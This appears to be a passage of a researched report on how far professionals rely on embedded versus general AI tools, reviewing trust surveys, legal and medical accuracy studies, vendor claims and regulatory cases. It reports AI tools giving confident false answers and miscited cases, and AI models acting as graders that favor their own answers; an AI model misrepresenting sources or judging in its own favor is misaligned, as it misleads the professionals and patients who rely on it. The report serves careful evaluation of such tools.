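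Liu and colleagues asked 77 people to use a GPT-4 chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarize an article and plan a trip. The chatbot gave them some plausible false information, and the researchers scored how much this influenced their final answers while a browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, copying and pasting. People who let more errors through tended to skip the task instructions and paste whole sections, while those who let fewer through tended to read the task first and edit what they pasted. A company might use such patterns to spot careless use in its logs, but it would first have to test them in its own software, where users may accept a draft with one click without pasting anything.

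The hardest choice is how often the AI should be wrong. The hotel-review AI was 86% accurate on its full test set, but Schemmer and colleagues selected reviews so that half of its advice was wrong, which gave them eight errors per person from only 16 reviews. However, people who often see errors probably look harder for them, so the result is weak evidence about a tool that is wrong one time in 50.

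A realistic error rate leaves very few errors to study. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a person who reviews 20 outputs sees one error on average. Forty people divided between two products would see about 20 errors per product. If reviewers accepted ten of those 20, the estimated over-reliance would be 50%, with a confidence interval of roughly 30% to 70%. That study would be too small to distinguish between the 40% and 60% rates in the worked example.

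Showing each person more errors helps less than it seems to, because one careless person may miss all of them. Researchers can report results for the first error separately, in case catching it makes people more alert. They can also make the comparison fairer by using the same inflated error rate in both products, though neither product's figure will match everyday work.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose two groups of lawyers each review a brief seeded with ten errors: eight wrong page numbers and two misstated decisions. The first group misses six wrong page numbers, so its over-reliance is 60%. The second misses two wrong page numbers and both misstated decisions, so its over-reliance is 40%. If a misstated decision counts ten times as much as a wrong page number, the first group has missed 21% of the total weight and the second 79%. The weights are partly a matter of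 judgment, so experts in the field should set them before anyone sees the results.

The time allowed also matters. Liu and colleagues set limits tight enough that participants would need the chatbot's help. Participants would probably have caught more errors with much more time. A hospital whose clinicians spend 40 seconds on a message should test them at about that speed.

The choice of participants also limits what studies can show. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and seven used a simulated AI. Experiments with such participants can test whether an interface makes errors easier to see, but not how years of using a research platform affect a lawyer's caution. A test of embedding therefore needs people who already use the host software.

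Finally, people tend to be more careful when they know someone is watching. Liu and colleagues' participants installed the tracking extension themselves, and the instructions warned that their pay might fall if they did not take the work seriously. They could well make more errors in their ordinary work. An employer can observe more normal behavior by telling staff that it will run tests in the next few months without saying when. The employer then has to catch every seeded error that staff miss before the error reaches a court, a patient or a tax authority.

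## Asking users how far they trust each version

The nearest thing to a direct comparison of the two placements is a survey at a German university.

### A university's own chatbot and ChatGPT

In late 2024, a large public university in Germany launched its own chatbot for students and staff. By default it ran on GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that also powered ChatGPT at the time. The university changed only one model setting, to make answers less varied. It put its name, logo and colors on the screen, added a meter showing each user's remaining monthly allowance, and made the chatbot available only on its internal network.

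In *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, Leon Hannig and colleagues surveyed 526 students and employees between March and May 2025 about the university's chatbot and ChatGPT. Of these, 116 used both at least once a month and rated each on the same scales from 1 to 5. Another 70 regularly used only the university's chatbot, and 217 regularly used only ChatGPT.

| Average rating, 1 to 5 | University's chatbot, users of both | ChatGPT, users of both | University's chatbot, users of it alone | ChatGPT, users of it alone |
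|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 | 3.33 | 3.27 |
| Hallucinations noticed | 3.23 | 3.85 | 3.40 | 3.75 |
| Own caution about hallucinations | 4.18 | 4.13 | 4.29 | 4.10 |
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 | 2.47 | 3.17 |

People who used both chatbots trusted the university's half a point more and noticed fewer hallucinations from it. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, and both also appeared among the 68 people who had never switched the university's chatbot to another model. Yet the same people said they were about equally careful with the two chatbots.

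The trust gap almost disappears among people who used only one of the chatbots. The results for those groups are hard to reconcile with a gap of more than about 0.27 points, roughly half the gap among users of both, so small sample sizes do not explain the difference. People who used both may have contrasted the chatbots because they rated them in a row, always starting with the university's. Some may also have started using the university's chatbot because they already had doubts about ChatGPT. On the other hand, people who use a single product have presumably found it good enough, which could hide a real gap. The groups also differed in other ways. Students made up half of all respondents but only 19% of those who used both.

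If the logo transferred trust in the university to the chatbot, people who trusted the university more should have shown a larger gap in trust between the two chatbots. Hannig and colleagues tested this and found no significant difference. People who trusted the university more tended to trust both chatbots more, including ChatGPT, perhaps because some people are more trusting than others. This is only weak evidence against trust transfer, because the researchers had planned for 250 users of both chatbots and got 116, so they could have missed a modest effect.

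Part of the gap may reflect privacy rather than the quality of the answers. The two chatbots differed most on privacy, where users had good reason to prefer the university's version because it kept their chats out of model training and processed their data within the EU. Only one of the four questions on the trust scale concerned the chatbot's ability, while the others covered general trust, good intentions and integrity. A user could rate the university's chatbot highly for protecting their data, yet expect it to make as many mistakes as ChatGPT.

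ChatGPT also always displayed a warning under the text box that it could make mistakes, while the university's chatbot warned users only on the login page. Without a constant reminder, users of the university's chatbot may have looked less hard for errors. They may also have come across fewer errors because of how they used it. 67% used ChatGPT to search for information, compared with 53% for the university's chatbot, and a false fact is easier to notice in an answer to a question than in a polished paragraph. Hannig and colleagues accounted for how often people used each chatbot, but not what they used it for.

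Hannig and colleagues suspect that users were wrong to think the university's chatbot hallucinated less, but neither of two tests shows that it was less accurate than ChatGPT. In the first, both systems answered 50 questions that tend to draw out popular misconceptions. The university's chatbot got 25 wrong and ChatGPT got 19 wrong, but with so few questions, the true error rate of the university's chatbot could plausibly be between about 7 percentage points lower and 31 points higher than ChatGPT's. The second test used 10,000 items to measure how well each system recognized hallucinations in existing text, and the university's chatbot did slightly better (71.9% against 70.1%).

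The finding on caution matters most for reliance, but it rests on the weakest measure. Only one of the measure's three questions asked whether people checked important information elsewhere. The others asked whether they avoided AI when facts were important and whether they reworded their prompts to get more reliable answers. People's answers to the three questions were not closely related, with an internal consistency of 0.40, when researchers usually want at least 0.7. On this measure, people who trusted a chatbot more did not report being less careful with it, as the correlation was close to zero for both products.

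Even without flaws, this survey would cover only part of what embedding involves. The university's chatbot had a familiar name, an employer's approval and a less visible warning. But people still opened it in its own window and typed a question, and it had no curated database to search. The results therefore provide little evidence about a clinician who opens a message and finds a finished reply.

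### A consumer survey with the opposite headline

PYMNTS's *Embedded AI Is Losing the Trust Race to Dedicated Platforms* appears to contradict the German result. PYMNTS, which publishes news and research on payments and commerce, surveyed 2,111 American adults in March 2026 about using AI in everyday activities. The share who called AI built into shops' apps and other websites the "most helpful" tool fell in six of eight categories, including by 12.1 percentage points in learning and self-improvement and 7.1 points in health and wellness. The share who chose dedicated AI platforms, such as chatbots, rose by 6.2 points in health and 3.1 points in finance and banking.

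Despite the headline, these figures measure helpfulness, not trust. A shopper might believe everything a store's assistant says about its stock and still find a chatbot more helpful because it can compare several stores. PYMNTS itself gives breadth as the explanation. The embedded tools could also have lost ground because the chatbots improved faster, even if the tools got no worse and users trusted them as much as before.

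A store's app also differs from professional software because people know it exists to sell them things, and few have the fifteen years of good experience with it that a lawyer may have with a research platform. Still, the survey shows that putting AI inside a familiar product isn't enough to make people prefer it.

### Surveys of lawyers and clinicians

Professionals usually say they trust specialist tools more than general ones. Most surveys reporting this come from companies that sell specialist tools.

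The most detailed figures on lawyers come from a July 2026 survey of 534 lawyers who work on contracts and already use AI. SimpleDocs, which sells an AI contract tool, produced the survey. *What Lawyers Want From Legal AI in 2026* (2026) summarizes it, and its publisher, Vaquill AI, also has an interest in the subject because it sells legal data for AI systems. Among lawyers who mainly used a specialist legal tool, 18% were "very confident" in its output, compared with 7% of those who mainly used a general one. Including those who were "confident", the figures were 62% and 36%.

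SimpleDocs' own customers made up 50 of the 107 users of specialist tools, but they don't seem to account for the difference in the "very confident" figures. No tool scored above 18%, so at most nine of those 50 were very confident. That leaves about ten of the other 57, also 18%. Selection is a bigger problem, because each lawyer rated only their main tool, and those who had chosen a specialist product probably already thought well of such products.

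Microsoft Copilot had the lowest score, with only 4% of its users very confident. Microsoft builds Copilot into Word, which most lawyers have used for their whole careers, so this result doesn't fit well with the idea that people trust AI more when it is inside software they already trust. Users of two specialist contract tools also worked mostly inside Word, and specialist tools as a group scored much better. Being built into Word therefore can't be enough to make users confident. The comparison is rough, though, because Copilot also exists as a separate chatbot, and some lawyers may use it only because their employer supplies it.

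LexisNexis' *Scaling up* (2026) surveyed 543 legal professionals in the UK, and 81% said they felt more comfortable using AI grounded in legal sources, up from 70% a year earlier. The question favors LexisNexis' own products. Few lawyers would say they preferred AI without legal sources, so the answers measure approval of a feature rather than trust in any product. Lawyers also grew more worried about AI in general, with the share concerned about inaccurate output rising from 57% in early 2024 to 83%. In an earlier LexisNexis survey, which Law Gazette reported, 88% of lawyers who used only legal AI felt more confident in its output, but these lawyers had already decided against general tools.

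The wording of a survey question can greatly affect how much trust users report. Ironclad (2026), which sells AI software for contracts, surveyed more than 800 legal professionals and announced that 99% of lawyers "trust using AI." A lawyer who uses AI to tidy up emails could agree with that statement and still not be "very confident" in its answers about a contract.

Surveys of clinicians have the same difficulty. EBSCO (2026), which sells the medical reference tool DynaMed, reported that 80% of 1,000 American clinicians trusted guidance from "evidence-based" AI, but its announcement gave no matching figure for general tools. In a parallel survey of 1,000 consumers, 66% said their trust in a medical recommendation would rise if an evidence-based tool was involved, and 54% said it would fall if a general one was. The survey favored the sponsor's kind of product by defining evidence-based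 tools as drawing only on peer-reviewed research and clinical guidelines, and general ones as relying on "broad, unvetted internet data." It also wrongly called ChatGPT and Gemini open-source.

For *Defining AI's role in the care setting remains a key challenge*, Wolters Kluwer, which sells UpToDate, asked doctors and nurses to rank what mattered when they evaluated an AI tool. 51% of clinicians put being built by a trusted medical resource in their top two, and 49% put smooth integration with their existing software there. Only 35% put the tool's ability to cite its sources and explain its conclusions in their top two, and among doctors only 24% did. Wolters Kluwer has an interest in this result because it has a trusted medical name, and a low ranking doesn't mean that doctors ignore sources. Still, if clinicians choose tools by the maker's name more often than by whether they can check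 the answers, embedded AI will benefit from the name even when its answers are wrong.

These percentages come from lawyers and clinicians, and there is no good reason to assume that accountants or financial analysts would give similar ones.

### The tools professionals actually use

People trust specialist products more than general ones, but several surveys find that they use them far less, so trust does not seem to decide which tool they open. Two of these surveys cover lawyers. The State Bar of Texas, a professional body with no AI product to promote, published *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026). The business-software company 8am ran the other, which ABA Journal reported in *AI usage among lawyers swells despite little governance and training*. *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026), which covers doctors and nurses, comes from Elsevier, the maker of ClinicalKey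 AI. The exception is an academic survey of one American hospital by Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*.

| Respondents | Source | Use general tools | Use specialist tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas attorneys who use AI | State Bar of Texas | 63% (ChatGPT) | 30% (Westlaw/CoCounsel) |
| Legal professionals | 8am, in ABA Journal | Nearly 70% | 42% |
| Doctors and nurses who use AI | *Clinician of the Future 2026* | 56%, frequently or always | 34%, frequently or always |
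| 54 clinicians at one hospital | Bagla and colleagues | 11% | 56% |

Price and access probably explain much of this. ChatGPT has a free version, while a legal research platform is expensive for a firm. The hospital results fit this explanation, because almost all specialist use there was of OpenEvidence, which is free to verified medical professionals in the United States. The survey also let each person name only one platform, so it would have missed anyone who used ChatGPT as a second choice.

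OpenEvidence is a specialist tool, but this hospital had not built it or any other AI into its systems for these tasks, so clinicians had to find it themselves. Surveys that compare "specialist" with "general" tools therefore group AI embedded in other software with standalone specialist chatbots. Their results are much better evidence about the effects of the specialist label and the better database than about the effect of the AI's place in the workflow. Embedding may affect whether people use AI at all. Of the 18 clinicians who did not use it, seven said one reason was that the hospital had not endorsed it or made it available through its systems, including the health record.

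### The same text under different labels

Separating a product's name from its quality takes an experiment that shows people the same text under different names.

Vendors sometimes come close to this but don't manage it. Doximity, an online network for doctors, makes an assistant called DoxGPT. In Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026), doctors put their own questions to DoxGPT and rival tools, then compared the answers in 1,315 pairs. In 67% of the comparisons, they rated the answer they preferred "nearly the same" as the other or only a "bit better." Even so, when they stated a preference, they tended to favor DoxGPT. In Doximity's *Resident Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026), doctors in training chose DoxGPT's answer 69% of the time, OpenEvidence's 24% and ChatGPT's 6%. The doctors used each platform themselves, so they knew which product each answer came from. When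 the answers are nearly alike, a familiar name could easily affect which one a doctor prefers. General models won the blind test at NYU Langone that Spichak describes, but it involved different tools and questions.

Controlled experiments have mostly compared human labels with AI labels. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), participants read health information written by either a person or a language model, and the researchers varied the label independently of the writer. AI-written text received an average trust score of 3.92 when the label credited human professionals and 3.78 when it credited AI. The text mattered at least as much as the label, since human-written information labeled as AI scored 3.56.

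Labels made a larger difference in *Label Over Logic?* (2026), where people judged comments, some of which contained faulty reasoning. Among the 415 participants who correctly remembered the label they had seen, average trust was 3.69 for comments labeled as human and 2.88 for those labeled as AI. Comments without a label scored 2.71. The results also weakly suggest that labels distract people from the reasoning. Participants who saw no label were slightly less confident when judging faulty comments than sound ones. That drop was not significant in the labeled groups, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

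A general introduction to AI seems to affect trust much less than a label on a particular text does. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI* (Guidi, Reina and colleagues, 2025), 280 Italians each read a history of AI, an account of its technical abilities, or a recipe for tiramisu. They then imagined using AI systems in medicine, insurance and personal relationships. Those who had read about AI trusted the systems no more than those who had read the recipe. The system's purpose had a clear effect, and participants trusted insurance tools most and relationship tools least. They also trusted systems that recommend things more than systems that generate them. If that holds for real products, users might trust a research platform's AI more when it suggests cases than when it writes the brief.

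None of these three experiments tested the same answer under the names of two rival AI products. "Human or AI" is a much bigger contrast than "Westlaw's AI or ChatGPT," because readers know that a machine wrote both of the latter. A brand name could therefore have a smaller effect than these labels did. It could also have a larger effect among professionals who have depended on the brand for years, but none of the experiments recruited participants on that basis.

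### Low trust and heavy use

People often use AI they say they don't trust. Healio, a medical news publisher, surveyed more than 600 health professionals and found that 44% of those with low or very low trust in AI still used it in their clinical practice, according to Health Data Management's *Consumers and clinicians rapidly increase use of AI, despite concerns* (2026). ZoomRx, whose research is aimed at drug marketers, found that physicians placed medical AI platforms only in the second tier for trust. Yet when comparing treatments, they preferred these platforms as often as established tools such as UpToDate (29% each). Neither result shows whether respondents checked the AI's output.

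Lower trust does not necessarily make people harder to influence, either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), explicit warnings about a flattering chatbot slightly reduced people's trust in it but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. Similarly, an embedded product's name could raise trust scores without making people accept more errors. Or people may say they are equally careful with both products but let more errors through in the one that feels safe.

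Trust surveys are still useful for deciding where to test. An employer should first examine how well the most confident users of a specialist tool check its output, particularly if they trust it because of the maker's name. But a half-point difference in trust on a five-point scale can't be converted into a number of missed errors. To measure reliance at the German university, researchers would have needed to plant the same errors in both chatbots.

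## Checking vendors' accuracy claims against independent tests

Users of the German university's chatbot trusted it more than ChatGPT, but nobody had good evidence that it was more accurate. People who buy professional software often lack such evidence too, and the first accuracy figure they see usually comes from the vendor. The value of such a claim depends on what the vendor promises, how it defines its terms, what it compares the product with, and who chose the test questions.

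### How to read an accuracy claim

LexisNexis advertised that Lexis+ AI provided "linked hallucination-free legal citations." Suppose our lawyer asks it about dog bites, and it answers that a landlord is always liable, with a link to a real decision that held the opposite. The false answer could lose the case, but the link works and the decision exists, so the advertisement is still true if "hallucination" means an invented case. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, point out that a tool could meet this standard by answering every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools.

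When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered a real opinion written by a different judge.

Even within one company, "hallucination" can mean different things. A Thomson Reuters executive said in February 2024 that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in Westlaw's AI. According to Magesh and colleagues, one executive at the company seemed to count only invented cases, statutes and regulations as hallucinations, while another had defined them as plausible responses that are "completely false." Neither definition covers an answer that cites a real case but gets one sentence in ten wrong.

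Some claims are too vague to test. Thomson Reuters markets its products as "Fiduciary-Grade AI." A fiduciary is a person, such as a trustee or lawyer, who is legally required to act in someone else's interest. The phrase implies that level of care, but on its own it doesn't specify a task, an error rate or a rival product, so no test result could prove it wrong. A buyer needs a claim that a test could disprove, such as "on questions about state landlord law, fewer than 5 answers in 100 contain a false statement," and the name of whoever checked it.

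Other claims are precise but rest on tests that measure the wrong thing. Bruce (2026) reported in September, in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, that an OpenEvidence model called Darwin had scored 100% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams. MedQA is public, so a model may have seen the answers in training. OpenEvidence itself had raised this objection in June, after general models beat it on the same test. Kucharski notes in *Benchmark bickering* that the company had also announced a perfect score on the US licensing exam the summer before. A hospital would want to know whether its doctors will use the same model that was tested, and how that model does on unpublished questions.

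In medicine, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave OpenEvidence 150 standard prompts and examined all 4,979 references in its answers. They confirmed none as fabricated, but they did not test whether the references supported what OpenEvidence had written. Answers averaged about 33 references each, so few doctors will check this themselves.

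It also helps to read the terms of use alongside the advertisement, because the terms set out what the vendor is responsible for when the product fails. If they disclaim accuracy and tell customers to check every answer, the customer will bear the consequences of a false one, whatever the advertisement promised. A Thomson Reuters official said in 2023 that the company avoided hallucinations "by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw." When researchers later found many hallucinations, the company replied that it had been clear with customers that the product could produce inaccuracies. That reply is a better guide than the 2023 claim for a law firm deciding how much checking to require.

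### The 2024 test of Lexis+ AI and Westlaw

Magesh and colleagues ran the first systematic test of the two big legal platforms' AI. They assembled 202 questions and publicly registered them in March 2024, before running any, so they could not later choose the questions that made the products look bad. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar exam practice material. Another 70 had answers that depended on the court or the date, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have fallen on solar panels.

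The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. They counted it as incomplete if the tool refused to answer, did not address the question, or gave correct information without a citation. They counted an answer as accurate only if it was correct and properly supported. Another person graded 48 of the answers without seeing the first grades and agreed with 85% of them.

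The products were Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that draws only on practical guides by the company's lawyers. The last column of the table gives the share of answers that were hallucinated, after excluding incomplete answers from the total.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, when it gave a direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
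| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | About 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | About 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | About 18% | Nearly half |

GPT-4, the general model used for comparison, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. All three legal products hallucinated less often, so the vendors were right that retrieval helps. But Practical Law's AI did better largely because it often gave no usable answer. When it or Westlaw's AI answered directly, the answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

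Length explains part of Westlaw's poor result. Its answers averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single false statement was enough for an answer to count as containing a hallucination. If Lexis+ AI had written 350 words with the same number of errors per word, roughly 31% of its direct answers would have contained a hallucination instead of 21%. That increase accounts for less than half of the gap between the two tools. Longer answers are also a drawback for the lawyer, who has more statements to check.

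Many of the errors would be hard to notice. Westlaw's AI cited a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had held. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the decision that had struck it down. A lawyer who clicked on the link would see a real case about the right law, and would have to read it to find the mistake. Retrieval also did not prevent all invention, since Westlaw's AI quoted a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist.

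The comparison puts GPT-4 at a disadvantage. It had no access to any database or to the web, whereas the chatbots people use today can usually search the web. The researchers also instructed it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which made its answers easier to compare with those of the legal tools but probably led it to make more false statements.

Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study, in May 2024, had tested Practical Law's AI instead of the Westlaw product that lawyers would use for case research. The researchers answered that the company had refused them access to the Westlaw product. They then got access, ran the questions between May 23 and 27, and found that it had the highest hallucination rate of the three. Thomson Reuters also said that its own testing showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers ask. LexisNexis replied that it had not promised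 perfection, only linked citations free of hallucinations.

The 90% and 42% figures could both be correct. Customers may ask easier questions than the researchers did, and Thomson Reuters may have counted a correct answer with a poor citation as accurate. But the researchers published their definitions and questions, so anyone can check whether the questions were too hard, while customers cannot examine the vendor's internal test.

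These figures describe products from the spring of 2024, which both companies have since replaced. In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, published results for ChatGPT and three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 legal research questions. All four scored between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% for lawyers working without AI. The specialist tools were no more accurate than ChatGPT on average, but they cited better authorities. Neither Westlaw nor Lexis took part, so the test doesn't measure how far those two platforms have improved. The results suggest that by late 2025 a general chatbot had caught up with specialist tools on accuracy, but that a legal database still helped with finding the right source to cite.

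### General models against medical tools

Newer studies in medicine contradict each other. The dispute began with an NYU Langone study that ranked general models above OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. UpToDate Expert AI is closer to embedded AI than OpenEvidence is, because its publisher added it to a reference work that doctors had trusted for decades.

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) used two public tests, MedQA and HealthBench. HealthBench is a set of health conversations with detailed marking schemes that OpenAI wrote with physicians. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version of the paper on June 12, 2026, with newer models and a third test.

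The researchers drew 500 questions from MedQA. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 97.4% right, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The researchers also drew 500 prompts from HealthBench, and three AI models marked the answers by majority vote. The third test used 100 questions that NYU clinicians had asked the hospital's private version of GPT during their work. Twelve physicians scored the answers in a blind comparison, from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity.

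| | HealthBench score | NYU clinicians' questions, average from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3% | 3.17 |

The journal's *Peer Review File* for the study, which contains the averages for the third test, shows that the researchers also tested the AI summaries that appear above ordinary Google search results. These scored 3.27, about the same as the two medical products.

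Much of the difference on the third test may reflect communication and refusals rather than medical facts. The physicians did not flag significantly more hallucinations or harmful content in any one system's answers. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, scoring 2.84, and the researchers concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. UpToDate refused 19% of the questions, while the general models refused between 1% and 3%. Refusals probably lower a system's score, but they also give users no answer to over-rely on.

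The physicians' optional comments on low-scoring answers were less favorable to OpenEvidence. Physicians described 12 omissions of safety-critical information in its answers, compared with 2 to 4 for each general model. These counts are only suggestive, because physicians could choose whether to comment and the researchers sorted the comments into categories afterwards.

### What the reviewers objected to

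One reviewer of the first version called its design circular because OpenAI had built HealthBench, an OpenAI model was the only marker, and another OpenAI model scored highest. The reviewer also asked why anyone should assume that the general models had not seen the public test questions in training. The researchers responded by adding the NYU questions and replacing the single marker with a panel of three models, but these were the models under test. The reviewer remained unhappy and wrote, "We are being played by the tech companies." The researchers eventually agreed to treat the physicians' scores as their main evidence and HealthBench as a supplement.

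Another objection was that the researchers accessed the general models and the medical products differently. They sent questions to the general models through an API, an interface that lets one program query another automatically. The medical companies did not offer them an API, so they typed questions into the products' websites, which may add hidden instructions or shorten the answer. The researchers replied that doctors also use the medical products through these websites. This is a good reason for a hospital to use the results when choosing a product, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether medical specialization improves the underlying AI.

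OpenEvidence raised several of the same points in public. According to Kucharski, it also gave an example of HealthBench marking an answer down by 20% for lacking a particular email header. The company alleged a conflict of interest too, saying that the NYU team had asked for its API to power a competing product and that the study "coincidentally appeared" after OpenEvidence declined. Spichak reports that the researchers first submitted the study in December 2025 and that they stand by their results and disclosures.

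### A second study with the opposite result

*Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence approached a different group of researchers about a new comparison three days after the *Nature Medicine* article. The researchers had results in less than two weeks.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June. They showed 149 practicing physicians pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, without naming the systems. Each physician saw questions from their own specialty and judged which answer was better on accuracy, clinical usefulness, source quality, ease of checking and completeness.

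The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on the other four measures.

OpenEvidence won 38% of its accuracy comparisons with Claude, 41% of those with Gemini and 45% of those with GPT-5.5, and the rest were ties or losses. When the researchers counted only answers that physicians rated "much better," its accuracy lead fell to 9.6 points. That is still a real lead, but physicians saw little or no difference in many cases, so saying they "preferred OpenEvidence" could be misleading.

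### Why the two studies could disagree

| | NYU study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the real questions | 100 that NYU clinicians asked the hospital's GPT | 620 that doctors asked OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12 physicians | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Task for graders | Score each answer separately | Compare two answers side by side |
| How researchers reached OpenEvidence | Its website | Its API |
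| OpenEvidence's role | None | Supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the graders |

Each study drew its real questions from the users of a product that then did well on them. Doctors probably send different questions to different tools, and they learn to phrase questions so that their usual tool answers them well. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher on the NYU study, told Palmer that the NYU questions tended to be short and OpenEvidence's far longer. OpenEvidence has also tuned its product to the kinds of questions its users ask. A hospital could therefore get either result, depending on which product its doctors already use.

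The source of the questions can't be the whole explanation. Feng and colleagues also had physicians compare answers to 187 questions from HealthBench, and OpenEvidence again led, by 14.1 points on accuracy. In the NYU study, it had trailed every general model on HealthBench by at least 14 points. The studies used different product versions and samples of questions, but the most obvious difference is that the NYU study had AI models grade answers against a marking scheme, while Feng and colleagues relied on physicians' own opinions.

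There is some evidence that AI graders are unreliable here. Feng and colleagues had the three general models judge the same pairs as the physicians. GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, and the three models' combined ranking of the four systems had almost no correlation with the physicians' ranking (−0.07). Yet the AI graders generally rated OpenEvidence best, as the physicians did, so the bias doesn't always decide the winner. AI grading bias also can't explain the NYU researchers' third test, where all twelve physicians ranked the general models above the medical tools.

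OpenEvidence's part in the second study calls for some caution. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the survey. Just over half of the graders had an OpenEvidence account, and they favored its answers on accuracy by 33.8 points, compared with 22.6 among the others. They may have recognized its style. But even graders without an account preferred its answers, and the researchers had no ties to the company, fixed their analysis in advance and released the questions, answers and ratings. A bigger worry is that a company that has just lost one comparison has good reason to commission another on its own users' questions, but much less reason if it expects to lose again.

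A win difference does not measure how many answers were wrong, because one of two answers can win even if both recommend the wrong dose. Better sampling would not fix this, and without the number of wrong answers, we can't work out how many errors users will pass on. The median physician also took only 127 seconds to read two answers and make five judgments, which is enough time to form an impression of accuracy but not to look up the sources.

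The researchers randomly chose about a third of the physicians to see the answers' citations as well as the text. In that group, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was 35.7 points instead of 24.7, and its lead on ease of checking was 59.7 points instead of 26.2. Good references may have helped physicians recognize better answers. They may also have revealed which product was which, or made the same text look more accurate to physicians who had no time to open them.

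### Counting harmful errors

A third group, the ARISE research network, counted errors instead of preferences. It built a test called NOHARM from more than 1,000 clinical questions, drawn from real requests for specialists' advice, and rated the harm that each plausible response could do. Palmer reports that the four medical tools in the July 2026 NOHARM results made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general models. The most common severe error was leaving out a critical recommendation.

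This is the most useful of the three results for deciding how far to rely on a tool, because it gives an error rate and concerns the mistakes that matter most. It clearly favors the medical tools. However, the four companies had agreed to take part, and the researchers had privately shown companies the results of an earlier round of manual testing, so a company that knew roughly how it would do could decline. UpToDate Expert AI does not appear in the published results, and its owner said it evaluates requests for access carefully because research methods vary so much.

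The companies that did take part used the study in their advertising. Doximity announced that it had outranked OpenEvidence, although the differences among the four medical tools were not statistically significant. OpenEvidence cited a different part of the study, a trial in which some doctors could use any tool they liked. It claimed in its press release headline that physicians chose it more often than all other AI chatbots combined, and argued that doctors' daily use "can only be earned, one accurate answer at a time." But doctors may also choose it because it is free.

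Vendors also influence which tests take place. OpenEvidence's chief executive told Palmer that the company would give researchers API access case by case, and only if it could be "very vocal" about how they should do the work. Doximity also said it would be selective. In law, Thomson Reuters sold Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research to law firms without making it generally available for research. A buyer who finds several favorable studies of a product may want to check whether the vendor controlled who could test it.

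### When regulators have acted

Officials have taken action against a few companies over their accuracy claims. The case closest to embedded AI involved Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarized patients' records for hospitals. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas attorney general concluded that its figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals, and announced a settlement in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but it agreed to define any such figure it advertised and explain how it had calculated it.

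Simple arithmetic would have given a hospital reason to doubt the advertised error rate. To show with 95% confidence that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries, a company would need experts to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes per summary, that would take 25,000 hours. A vendor that advertises such a rate should be able to say who checked the summaries.

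DoNotPay sold consumers a subscription to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer." The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had never tested whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer. An order that became final in February 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and stop making such comparisons without evidence.

Later that year the FTC also acted against Workado, which claimed that its AI-text detector was 98% accurate. Independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general text, not much better than chance. According to the FTC, Workado had built the tool to classify academic writing but advertised it for all kinds of text. An embedded AI can be similarly less accurate than claimed if its vendor tests it on tidy sample documents and a hospital then uses it on real records.

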